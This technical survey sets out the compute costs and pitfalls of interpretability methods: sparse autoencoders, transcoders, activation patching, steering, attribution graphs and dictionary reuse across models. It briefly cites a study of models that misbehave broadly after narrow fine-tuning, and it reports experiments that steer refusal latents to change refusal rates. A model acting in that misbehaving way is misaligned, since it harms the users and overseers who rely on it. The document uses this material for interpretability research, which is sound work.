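Many researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a smaller set of SAEs. For Gemma 3 27B, the four-layer set that Google DeepMind recommends for most work takes less than 6 GB in 16-bit precision with 64K latents per SAE. Researchers who need every layer can use the 16K dictionaries, which take 22 GB in total. The model and these dictionaries together take 76 GB, which leaves very little room on an H100 for the text being processed.

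### The GPU-hours of one study

Actual studies use more compute than these formulas suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, published in October 2026, reports its compute use in unusual detail. Its main finding is that many transcoder latents nearly copy single neurons. The experiments ran on H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s but have more memory.

| Work | H200-hours |
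|---|---|
| Training Top-k transcoders at one layer of Gemma 3 4B | 300 |
| Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B | 140 |
| Training JumpReLU transcoders | 225–350 |
| Caching activations for probes | 75 |
| Drawing attribution graphs | 65 |
| Caching 10 million tokens for interpretability tests | 40 |
| Testing for two-word phrases | 30 |
| Smaller experiments | about 20 |

The study gives a total of 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, although its entries add up to only 900 to 1,020. At Runpod's price of $5.29 an hour, the stated total would cost $5,300 to $6,300. The total excludes exploratory runs that produced no reported numbers and several thousand CPU-hours for fitting the probes. Transcoder training takes up about three-quarters of the listed hours and caching for probes about 8%, although the study describes both as dominating the total.

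A free release could have replaced only part of this training, because some of it was done to compare transcoders with different widths or random starting weights. The remaining work, about 230 H200-hours, would cost around $1,200 at Runpod. Any study of free transcoders might include much of this work.

The 40 hours for caching 10 million tokens are far more than the formula predicts. Running Gemma 3 4B over that much text should take less than three minutes on an H200, and Gemma 3 27B should take about 18 minutes. Encoding with large dictionaries and repeating the work for several of them probably explain part of the difference. According to the study, most of its figures are overestimates and may include runs that were set up inefficiently.

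Storing activations is more worthwhile when slow code makes them expensive to rebuild. If a researcher really needs 40 H200-hours to rebuild a cache, that costs about $210 at Runpod. Ten million activations from one layer of Gemma 3 4B take up 102 GB, which costs about $2.40 to store for ten days or $24 for a hundred. That researcher would easily meet DeepMind's rule at ten days and almost meet it at a hundred. Storing all 34 layers for ten days would cost about $58, still much less than rebuilding the cache. The study reused its own caches, and two of its later evaluations needed no GPU time.

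## Patching, ablation, steering and circuit tracing

A cache records which latents are active on a text, but not whether the model uses them. To find out, a researcher has to change a latent and see whether the output changes. Stored activations don't help much, because a change at one layer alters everything the model computes afterwards. Each change needs a new run of the model, so the compute a study needs depends on how many latents the researcher tests and how much text the model generates in each test.

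### Changing one latent

*Activation patching* replaces a value inside one run of the model with the value from another run. Suppose a latent at layer 12 seems to represent France, and the researcher wants to know whether the model uses it to complete "The capital of France is". The test takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the France prompt, and record the probability of "Paris" and the latent's weight at each token.
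2. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and record the latent's weight there, which is probably zero.
3. Run the France prompt again, but swap in the weight from the Italy prompt at layer 12 and let the later layers respond.
4. Compare the new probability of "Paris" with the one from step 1.

The difference is the latent's *indirect effect*. If $m$ is the measured output and $a$ is the latent's weight:

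$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

*Ablation* is the same test but replaces the latent's weight with zero or its average, so it needs no second prompt. *Steering* raises or lowers the weight by a chosen amount while the model generates text, and the researcher then compares the texts.

### Counting the passes

Steps 1 and 2 record the weights of all latents at once, but step 3 tests only one at a time. Exact patching therefore takes one forward pass per latent per prompt. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), the paper on a free library for this kind of work, says this takes a lot of compute even for small models.

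Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 2.6 billion parameters. With a dictionary at every layer and an L0 of 70, a prompt of 20 tokens has 70 × 26 × 20 = 36,400 active latents. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, each forward pass takes about $10^{11}$ FLOP, so ablating every active latent one at a time takes $3.8 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. An H100 does this in about 8 seconds at the rate assumed earlier. A thousand such prompts take about 2 hours and cost $6.

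Code can reduce this further by reusing results from earlier layers and earlier tokens, which changing a latent doesn't affect. This saves about three-quarters of the arithmetic on average. Longer prompts need more compute because they have more latents to test and each test takes longer. A prompt of 200 tokens needs 100 times the compute of a prompt of 20, or about 13 minutes.

*Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all the latents together. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each latent's weight changes, and multiplies it by the size of the swap:

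$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

One backward pass computes this gradient for every latent in the model, so the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many latents there are. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass if the software skips the weight gradients, which only training needs.

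*Integrated gradients* is a more accurate version that averages the gradient at several points between the clean weight and the patched one. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of points.

| Method | Passes per prompt | Ideal H100 time, one prompt | Ideal H100 time, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation of every active latent | 36,400 forward | 8 seconds | 2 hours |
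| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.6 milliseconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | about 10 forward, 10 backward | 4 milliseconds | 4 seconds |

The last row assumes that all layers share the same ten steps. If the researcher handles the 26 layers separately, the time rises to about a tenth of a second per prompt, still far less than exact ablation takes.

### Where the gradient misleads

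Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, but patching usually makes a large one. Suppose the output is $m(a) = \min(a, 1)$, where $a$ is a latent's weight, so the output rises until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. If $a$ is 4 on the clean prompt, the gradient is zero, so the attribution patching estimate for removing the latent is also zero, even though removing it lowers the output by 1.

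Integrated gradients with ten steps is much more accurate. Going from 4 down to 0 in steps of 0.4, the method uses a slope of 0 at the first seven points and 1 at the last three. The average slope is 0.3, so the estimate is 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2, close to the true −1.

Language models have many flat regions. For example, the function that turns scores into probabilities flattens out when the model is almost certain of the next token, so the gradient can be tiny even for a latent that the prediction depends on. Hanna and colleagues therefore describe gradient methods as faster but lower in quality.

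Exact patching can mislead too. If either of two latents is enough to produce the answer, removing only one changes nothing, and the researcher has to remove both to see the effect. The 36,400 latents in the example form about 660 million pairs. Testing them all would take 38 hours of ideal H100 time for a single 20-token prompt, so researchers have to guess which latents to remove together.

Many studies use gradients to make a shortlist and then test the shortlist exactly. Testing the top 100 latents takes 100 forward passes, or 21 seconds of ideal H100 time for a thousand prompts. The shortlist can miss latents whose effects the gradients underestimate, so a random sample of the rejected latents is also worth testing.

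### From ideal seconds to real hours

The 8-second figure assumes the H100 runs at half its rated speed, but small jobs run slower than that. Gemma 2 2B's weights take 5.2 GB in 16-bit precision. Reading them from memory at the H100's rated 3.35 TB per second takes 1.6 milliseconds per pass, while the arithmetic for a 20-token prompt takes 0.2 milliseconds. Testing latents one at a time therefore takes nearly a minute per prompt and 16 hours for a thousand prompts.

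Batching solves much of this problem, because the GPU can read the weights once and use them for many copies of the prompt, each with a different latent changed. Each copy needs its own memory, which is scarce on a small card that already holds the model and its dictionaries. Software also adds delays. If the hooks and the Python code around them stretch each unbatched pass to 20 milliseconds, a thousand prompts take 200 hours.

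Generating text takes more compute. An ablation experiment can measure the probability of one next token, but a steering experiment usually tests whether the model writes something different. That requires generating perhaps 100 tokens, each of which needs another forward pass.

Steering also has to be repeated at several strengths, because nobody knows in advance how strongly to push a latent. A weak push may do nothing, and a strong one may produce nonsense. If the model samples its words at random, the researcher needs several random seeds as well, to tell an effect from chance. With 100 generated tokens, five strengths and three seeds, steering all 36,400 latents takes 90 times as much arithmetic as ablating them. For a thousand prompts, the ideal 2 hours for ablation become 190 hours for steering, which cost $570.

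Controls add more runs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, the study of Qwen3 models, also changed randomly chosen latents for comparison. Setting these to zero sometimes hurt performance, but amplifying them did not improve it. Without that comparison, a drop in performance after ablating the chosen latents would be weak evidence that they mattered.

### A planning study with 240 hours of steering

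*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) shows how these compute requirements add up. The researchers asked whether Gemma 2 2B chooses a later word in advance and writes towards it, or improvises one token at a time. They used a free Gemma Scope SAE on the MLP output of each of the model's 26 layers and trained none themselves.

Their definition of planning has two conditions:

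- **The latent points to a future token.** Its decoder direction raises the score of a word that the model will write later, placing that word among the latent's top few.
- **The latent influences the route to that token.** Subtracting a multiple of its direction changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the future word disappears from the text.

Testing every combination of layer, latent and token would have been impossible. With 26 layers, 16,000 latents per layer and 100 tokens, there are about 42 million combinations (the paper gives 4.2 million, apparently an arithmetic slip). Nainani and colleagues reduced the number in stages:

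1. They used attribution patching, with ten steps of integrated gradients, to find a small set of latents that accounts for the next token. Typical sets had 20,000 to 30,000 members, counting a latent once for each token where it appears.
2. They kept only the members that point to a future token, and grouped those that share a layer, a position and a target. An average group had about 50 members.
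3. They steered each whole group at several strengths and regenerated the text.
4. For groups that passed, they worked backwards to find the earliest position where the plan appeared, removing one member at a time.
5. They tested the remaining latents just before the future word, to see whether the model was improvising.

The study's attribution patching and steering took 250 GPU-hours on four NVIDIA A40s. The patching took about 10 of those hours and the steering about 240, or 96%. An A40 is five to seven times slower than an H100, depending on whether memory or arithmetic limits the speed, so the study would have taken roughly 40 to 50 hours on a single H100 and cost $120 to $150.

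Steering a group takes about a fiftieth of the compute needed to steer its members separately. If all 240 hours had gone to group tests, testing the members individually would have taken 12,000 hours. The actual saving was smaller because step 4 already removes members individually, but without group tests the project would clearly have been too large for a team with four A40s.

The findings depended on the steering. One test used a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier work at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans the rhyme when it completes this couplet. Gemma's chat version answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but no latents met both conditions. Latents for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, so the model appeared to be improvising.

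On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned. In a task about sorting pairs by their second element, it wrote `sorted(marks`, a comma, and then code that picks out element 1. Suppressing latents that point to the later "1" made it write a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the program failed its test.

The researchers examined 60 problems that the chat version solves and classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base version, which has had no instruction training, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been planning problems only about 1% of the time.

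Steering also helped explain one of those failures. On a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the base model was planning towards both a correct formula and a wrong one. Suppressing the latents for the wrong formula made it write the correct one. The researchers concluded that instruction training improves the choice between plans, and probably doesn't create planning.

That conclusion rests on a few dozen problems and one small model. The method gave no clear answer for the other 36 problems. Some steered outputs were streams of repeated words, so steering may have either removed a plan or broken the model. Those runs used as much compute as the successful ones. The team also applied SAEs from the base model to the chat version, which they may fit less well.

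*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied five Qwen3 models with a different method and simpler tasks. One prompt, "Someone who handles financial records is", requires the model to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this consistently. Multiplying the weights of the planning latents by five on failed examples made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. On 985 rhyming couplets, the larger models often found a rhyme but seldom planned far ahead.

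The studies all found that small open models mostly don't plan their rhymes. Their results seem to conflict on whether small models plan in general, since Nainani and colleagues found planning in a 2-billion-parameter model. The tasks and definitions differ too much to settle this without running one method on both families of models. Transcoders and SAEs are already available for both, so almost all the compute would go to interventions.

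### Attribution graphs

Patching measures how a latent affects the output but shows little of the path that effect takes through the model. An *attribution graph* shows the path for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for building these graphs, which replaces the model's MLP blocks with transcoders. The graph's nodes are active latents, input tokens, likely next tokens, and the transcoders' errors. Its edges show how strongly one node contributes to another.

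Because the method holds attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, each latent's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. For a source latent $s$ and a target latent $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. One backward pass from the target gives the contributions of all earlier nodes, so the software needs one backward pass per target. Ameisen and colleagues report that the total compute grows linearly with the number of active latents and that the backward passes account for most of it.

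A full graph for the 20-token prompt therefore takes 36,400 backward passes, as many passes as ablating every latent. Each pass skips the MLP blocks and so takes somewhat less compute than a normal backward pass, which makes 8 seconds an upper limit for the ideal time. Tracing takes less compute than exhaustive ablation mainly because the software can start from the output, trace the most influential latents first and leave out the rest. With a cap of 7,500 latents, the ideal time falls below 2 seconds.

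The cap is essential for longer prompts because the number of passes and the compute for each pass both rise with length, as with patching. The table of connections for 36,400 latents takes about 5 GB in 32-bit precision, and a prompt ten times as long needs 530 GB. Even at Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on only 260 prompts because of the expense.

#### Pruning

A finished graph can have millions of edges, far more than anyone can read. The pruning method measures each node's influence on the output through every possible path. It first takes the absolute values of the contributions and scales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, $A^2$ gives the strength of two-step paths, $A^3$ of three-step paths, and so on. The sum has a simple form:

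$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The software then keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a 95% threshold left 236.

Pruning saves the reader's time but not much compute if the software has already calculated the whole graph, so researchers often limit the graph beforehand. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps only the 4,096 most influential latents per prompt and then prunes those.

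People still have to interpret what remains by naming each latent and grouping those that do the same job into *supernodes*. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that covered all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work. Interpreting a thousand graphs by hand could easily take months, even if a rented H100 generated them in an afternoon.

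### What circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia provide

*circuit-tracer*, the open library behind many of these graphs, draws and prunes a graph, displays it in a browser, and lets the user change latents to test it. Hanna and colleagues report that it handles models of 14 billion parameters on one GPU, while earlier open tools had handled models of up to 2 billion.

The library saves memory by keeping the transcoders' decoders on disk and loading them only when needed, so total memory use is similar to the model's own. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, a packaged version that a third party maintains, lists 15 GB of memory as enough for Gemma 2 2B, and Colab's processors have that much. The page also lists defaults of at most 7,500 latents per graph and 256 backward passes per batch, so a full-sized graph takes about 30 batches.

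Larger models need GPUs with more memory. Qwen3-14B takes 28 GB in 16-bit precision before any graph is computed, so it is too large for Colab's 15 GB cards but fits on a 48 GB workstation card. The package also supports Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but only through a second, experimental backend that is slower and uses more memory.

People without a GPU can draw graphs on Neuronpedia for free. Each takes a few seconds, according to Neuronpedia, whose users had made almost 5,000 graphs soon after the launch. Visitors can also test what they find by suppressing or adding latents. In an example from *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025), Gemma 2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppressing the latents for Texas changes the answer to "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a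 latent for California changes it to "Sacramento".

The hosted version has tighter limits than the library. In August 2025, Lin said that graphs of Qwen3-4B were limited to 64 tokens and that steering didn't yet work for that model. He described both limits as temporary, so researchers would need to check the current ones before planning a study around the site. A limit of 64 tokens is enough for a question about Dallas, but not for the programming problems in the planning study, where each prompt and partial answer together took about 170 to 310 tokens.

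Neuronpedia has since added a separate tool that traces attention. An ordinary attribution graph holds attention fixed, so it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the final word, but not why the model attended to "Dallas".

### When the graph shows the wrong mechanism

The transcoders in a graph only imitate the model, and they can reproduce its output through a different mechanism. The graph then describes that mechanism instead of the model's. Cross-layer transcoders are especially prone to this because each latent can write directly to many later layers.

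*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a small logical model whose mechanism was known. The CLT turned a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step connections. If the model uses A to compute B and then B to compute C, the resulting graph may show A producing B and C separately. A reader would conclude that B played no part in C.

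The paper traces this to common sparsity penalties. The one that Ameisen and colleagues use, for example, depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a latent's decoder vectors. If a latent writes to nine layers with vectors of equal length, the joined vector is only three times as long as one of them. Nine separate latents would each incur the full penalty, so training can favour one early latent that writes to all nine layers, even when the model itself works in stages.

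The evidence from real language models is weaker, and the ICML paper calls it preliminary. It reports that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody can be sure which is right without knowing the true mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed such a case in their own work. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over many layers. The CLT graph did not show this interaction. They point out that if the model really works that way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

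In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT for GPT-2 small and tested it on a known mechanism, with mixed results. The model had to continue prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research had found neurons that make years after the starting year more likely and years before it less likely. The CLT found relevant latents, but some favoured large numbers regardless of the starting year.

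The case for CLTs is that their graphs are easier to read and leave less unexplained. For one prompt that Anthropic graphed both ways, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shorter paths are convenient, but the ICML result is a reason to be suspicious of them. Switching to per-layer transcoders doesn't remove the need for checks, because when Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the model and compared the responses, they found per-layer transcoders about as faithful as CLTs.

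Those comparisons show roughly how far to trust a graph. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent and compared the effects on later latents with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly. This is good enough to choose which latents to test, but a single arrow can still be wrong. They also found that discrepancies between the model and its imitation grow considerably over several layers.

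Neuronpedia presents attribution graphs as hypotheses that experiments need to validate, so researchers have to budget compute for interventions even when Neuronpedia generates the graph for free. Some of these experiments can hardly fail, which makes them uninformative. With attention held fixed, suppressing latent A will almost always weaken a latent B that the graph connects directly to A, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. It is more informative to test whether the effect goes on to reach a later latent C and the output.

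CLTs also complicate the tests, because adding a latent's direction at every layer it writes to can count its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead hold the changed MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers and let the model respond only after that range. They often try several ranges and strengths. Setting latents to zero is often too weak, so they push them to negative values.

These tests are still cheap for a short prompt. Testing ten supernodes at five strengths and 26 possible end layers takes 1,300 forward passes, or about 2 seconds on an H100 without batching. A thousand prompts would take a little over half an hour and cost less than $2. If each test has to generate 100 tokens, the same thousand prompts take about 56 hours without batching and cost $170, not counting repeats with different seeds.

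## When the free dictionary does not fit the question

All the experiments described so far relied on a dictionary already trained for the right model and layer, but for many questions no such dictionary exists. The gap may be small, as when only the base version of a chat model has dictionaries, or large, as when no producer has covered the model. The extra compute a researcher needs depends on how well an existing dictionary works outside the conditions it was trained for.

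### What the main releases cover

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Llama Scope | Qwen3-Instruct SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B-A3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B, 8B |
| Version | Base and chat | Base, except Qwen3.5-27B (chat) | Base | Chat |
| Layers | All | All | All | All, but only 0–8 for 8B |
| Sites | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | Residual stream | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream; residual stream only for 8B |
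| Transcoders | Every layer; CLTs for 270M and 1B | None | Every layer | None |
| SAE widths | 16K and 256K at every layer; also 64K, and 1M for the residual stream, at four layers | 32K to 80K; 32K and 128K for mixture-of-experts models | 32K, 128K | 16K and 65K (1.7B), 16K (4B), 65K (8B) |
| SAE L0 | 10 and 100 at every layer; 10, 50 and 150 at four layers | 50, 100 | Not listed | 80 and 160 (1.7B), 80 (4B), 160 (8B) |
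| Training text | Google's private pretraining mix; chat replies for the chat versions | Qwen's private pretraining data | SlimPajama (public) | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

The Llama Scope column comes from a comparison by He and colleagues at Alibaba, who made the Qwen3-Instruct set. Their comparison has no L0 figures and leaves out the widest dictionaries of both Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, so it may also be missing some Llama Scope widths.

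Even the largest suite has gaps. Google DeepMind offers SAEs with a million latents only for the residual stream at four layers of each model, which for Gemma 3 27B are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Someone studying layer 35 is limited to SAEs with 256K latents. The million-latent SAEs also need a lot of memory. One for the 27B model has about 11 billion parameters and takes 22.5 GB in 16-bit precision, so together with the model it nearly fills an 80 GB H100.

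Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven models, but only their residual streams. Researchers can use it to show that a concept is present at layer 20, but not whether an attention block or an MLP block put it there. It also has no transcoders for attribution graphs.

In the Qwen3-Instruct set from He et al., the SAEs for the largest model, the 8B, stop at layer 8. The best latents they found for making a model refuse requests were at layer 18 of the 1.7B model and layer 19 of the 4B model. Anyone who wants to repeat the refusal experiment on the 8B model will probably need a dictionary from somewhere else.

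### Chat models and other fine-tuned versions

Companies turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on conversations, and researchers often fine-tune models again for their own studies. A dictionary for the original model stays useful if this extra training leaves the directions in the model's activations roughly unchanged.

*DLM-Scope* (2026) tested whether SAEs trained on a base model also work on its chat version. It used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The study trained SAEs with identical settings on the base and chat versions, then replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's approximation of them. At five of the six layers tested, the two kinds of SAE had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions. They differed only at the deepest layer, which suggests that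 instruction training changes the end of the model most.

A dictionary can preserve a model's predictions overall but still fit one behaviour poorly. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) continued training Gemma Scope SAEs at five layers on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The original and chat-trained SAEs preserved the model's predictions about equally well, but differed in how well they rebuilt the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the model's activations.

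The cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction was 0.86 for the original SAEs and 0.98 for the chat-trained ones, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Since $1 - 0.86^2 \approx 0.26$, the original SAEs missed about a quarter of the direction's squared length, compared with 4% for the chat-trained SAEs, a difference that would matter to a researcher studying refusal.

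Gemma 3 users don't have to adapt base-model SAEs to the chat models themselves. Google DeepMind has already fine-tuned its base-model SAEs on the chat models' replies to prompts from public datasets. Its technical paper cites earlier DeepMind results indicating that moving from a base model to a chat model rarely requires replacing many latents.

Companies also reuse SAEs internally. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that start to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on bad examples from a narrow domain. Its SAE has 2.1 million latents and was trained on the base version of GPT-4o. Training used 136 billion tokens, 17 times as many as most Gemma Scope SAEs for the 9B model used. The researchers applied the SAE directly to later versions of GPT-4o. Training another SAE of that size for each version would have multiplied the compute needed.

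*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and ran free Gemma Scope 2 SAEs on the resulting models. The raw activations had a cosine similarity above 0.960 with the original model's, but the similarity between the lists of latents fell as low as 0.557. If the SAEs are accurate, fine-tuning changed the model's features much more than it changed the raw activations.

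Keeping the SAEs fixed doesn't show that the whole change came from the model, as the study concludes. A fixed SAE can give misleading results on activations unlike those it was trained on, and even at a cosine of 0.96, about 8% of an activation's squared length lies outside its old direction. Thresholds can also exaggerate small shifts. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 switches off completely when its input falls from 1.05 to 0.95. Someone repeating the experiment should check whether the reconstruction error rises after fine-tuning. If it does, part of the apparent change may come from the SAE.

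A closer fit does not always make a dictionary more useful, though. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs for fine-tuned models with SAEs for base models. On average, the fine-tuned-model SAEs had much lower reconstruction error and used far fewer latents, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detecting machine-generated text. A team that spent compute training new SAEs to lower the error could have ended up with a worse detector.

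### Pruned models and other model families

Pruning shrinks a model by removing some of its weights, and SAEs seem to work well on pruned models. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied official Gemma Scope SAEs to pruned models. On the full Gemma 3 1B, the SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained. This rose to 2.4% after half the weights were removed with Wanda, a method based on both the weights and the size of their inputs. Removing the smallest half of the weights did more damage, leaving 7.7% unexplained and reducing the number of active latents per token from 11.4 to 4.5.

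*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Wanda on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also found that pruning the SAE itself gave nearly the same results as training a new one for the pruned model. Neither result covers quantization, which stores weights at lower precision and is probably more common than pruning among people with small GPUs.

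A dictionary is harder to reuse on a different model, because the new model's activation vectors may have a different length and its directions don't line up with those of the first model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned maps between the residual streams of models of different sizes. Each map is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so a researcher can fold it into an SAE's weights and get an SAE for the other model. They found that small and large models represent features very similarly, and that starting from a transferred SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model.

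*SharedSAE* (2026) instead trains one dictionary on several models at once, then freezes it and attaches each new model by training an encoder and decoder for it. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B were both attached this way, with reconstruction scores within about 1% of those of SAEs trained specially for them. Tencent released Hunyuan-1.8B after the dictionary was finished, so this result tests the method on a new model from an unrelated company. The labels that researchers gave to the old latents also carry over, which may save more work than not having to train a new SAE.

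Both methods still require running the models and doing some training. The two models that joined the shared dictionary are also small, and the dictionary was designed for sharing from the start. The same approach is worth trying with a frozen Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, but it might not work there.

### Rare concepts and specialised text

A dictionary can fit the model perfectly and still lack the concept a researcher wants. Suppose a concept appears on a fraction $p$ of the training tokens, and giving it a latent would reduce the reconstruction error on those tokens by $s$. The average error then falls by:

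$$\Delta \mathcal{L} = p\,s$$

Training tends to allocate a dictionary's limited latents where $p\,s$ is largest. A latent for a disease that comes up on one token in a million, with $s = 1$, gains $10^{-6}$. A latent that slightly refines a common concept, with $p = 0.01$ and $s = 0.01$, gains $10^{-4}$, a hundred times as much. The disease may therefore get no latent even though the model represents it clearly.

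A wider dictionary would help because it has room for latents with smaller gains, which fits Google DeepMind's observation that wider SAEs capture features that narrower ones miss. Training on specialised text would also help, because it raises $p$. If the disease comes up on one token in a thousand in a medical collection, its latent gains $10^{-3}$, far more than the refinement does. Real training does not choose latents this neatly, but the arithmetic explains why a modest amount of relevant text could help more than a lot of general text.

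The measured gains are less certain than the theory. The refusal result is a direct comparison, but it covers only one direction at five layers, so it doesn't justify expecting the same improvement for medicine or law.

General text can also be good enough for training a chat model's SAE. He et al. trained theirs on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and still found latents that control refusal. They steered these latents to try to make the models refuse everything. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, steering one latent in Qwen3-4B raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 69% to 95% and of safe ones from 3% to 52%. Steering a random latent cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 2%. This control is useful but crude, because the scoring only detects phrases such as "I'm sorry" and would count gibberish as compliance.

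When He and colleagues compared SAEs on attention outputs at the same L0, they found that those of width 65K recovered the model's performance less reliably than those of width 16K. They suggest that the wider SAEs split stable features into narrower, less consistent ones. If a researcher can't find a concept in a 16K dictionary, a free 256K one is well worth trying, but paying to train one with a million latents might not help.

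A missing concept is harder to explain when the dictionary's training text is private. If Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope has no latent for a disease, outsiders can't count how often the disease appeared in the text, so they can't tell whether the dictionary was too narrow or was trained on too few examples. If a dictionary was trained on a public dataset such as SlimPajama or FineWeb-Edu, they can search the text for mentions of the disease.

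### Extreme activations and misleading scores

Users have to measure a free dictionary's error the way its producer intended before deciding that it fits badly. In language models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values on some tokens, often the first token of a text. These *massive activations* help direct the model's attention, but they distort the usual measure of an SAE's quality.

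That measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), for which lower is better. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the total splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

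SAEs usually rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, which makes the $w$ term close to zero. This leaves:

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w}$$

When the dominant direction holds 99% of the variance ($w = 0.99$), an SAE that misses 30% of the remaining variance still has a total error of 0.3%. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

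They then measured released dictionaries. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the median error outside the dominant direction was 1.02 to 1.05 times the total error, so the usual score is not misleading. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope.

The Qwen-Scope figure depends almost entirely on how the user handles extreme activations. *Qwen-Scope* reports that the Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms (lengths) during training, but does not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. Each removed about 0.8% of the activations at the early and middle layers they tested, and the ratios there fell from a range of 92 to 220 to about 1.03. The exact cutoff made little difference, but the score was almost meaningless without the filter.

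Users of Qwen-Scope need to filter out extreme activations before measuring error, and report the cutoff so that others can repeat the measurement. This matters most for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, where the Qwen team says outliers are most common, especially on the first token. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs need a different step because they centre and normalise each activation before encoding it. The same dictionary has a ratio of 10.9 instead of 1.03 when measured in the original units.

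The calculations take little compute. Delisle and Tan estimated the dominant direction from 50,000 activations, which a GPU can collect and process in seconds for a small model. It therefore makes sense to report the error both with and without that direction. The 1.1% error for Gemma 3 1B in the pruning study, for example, would become about 2.3% outside the dominant direction if Gemma Scope 2's median ratio applied to that SAE. That would still be good, but the same correction could change a comparison between two models.

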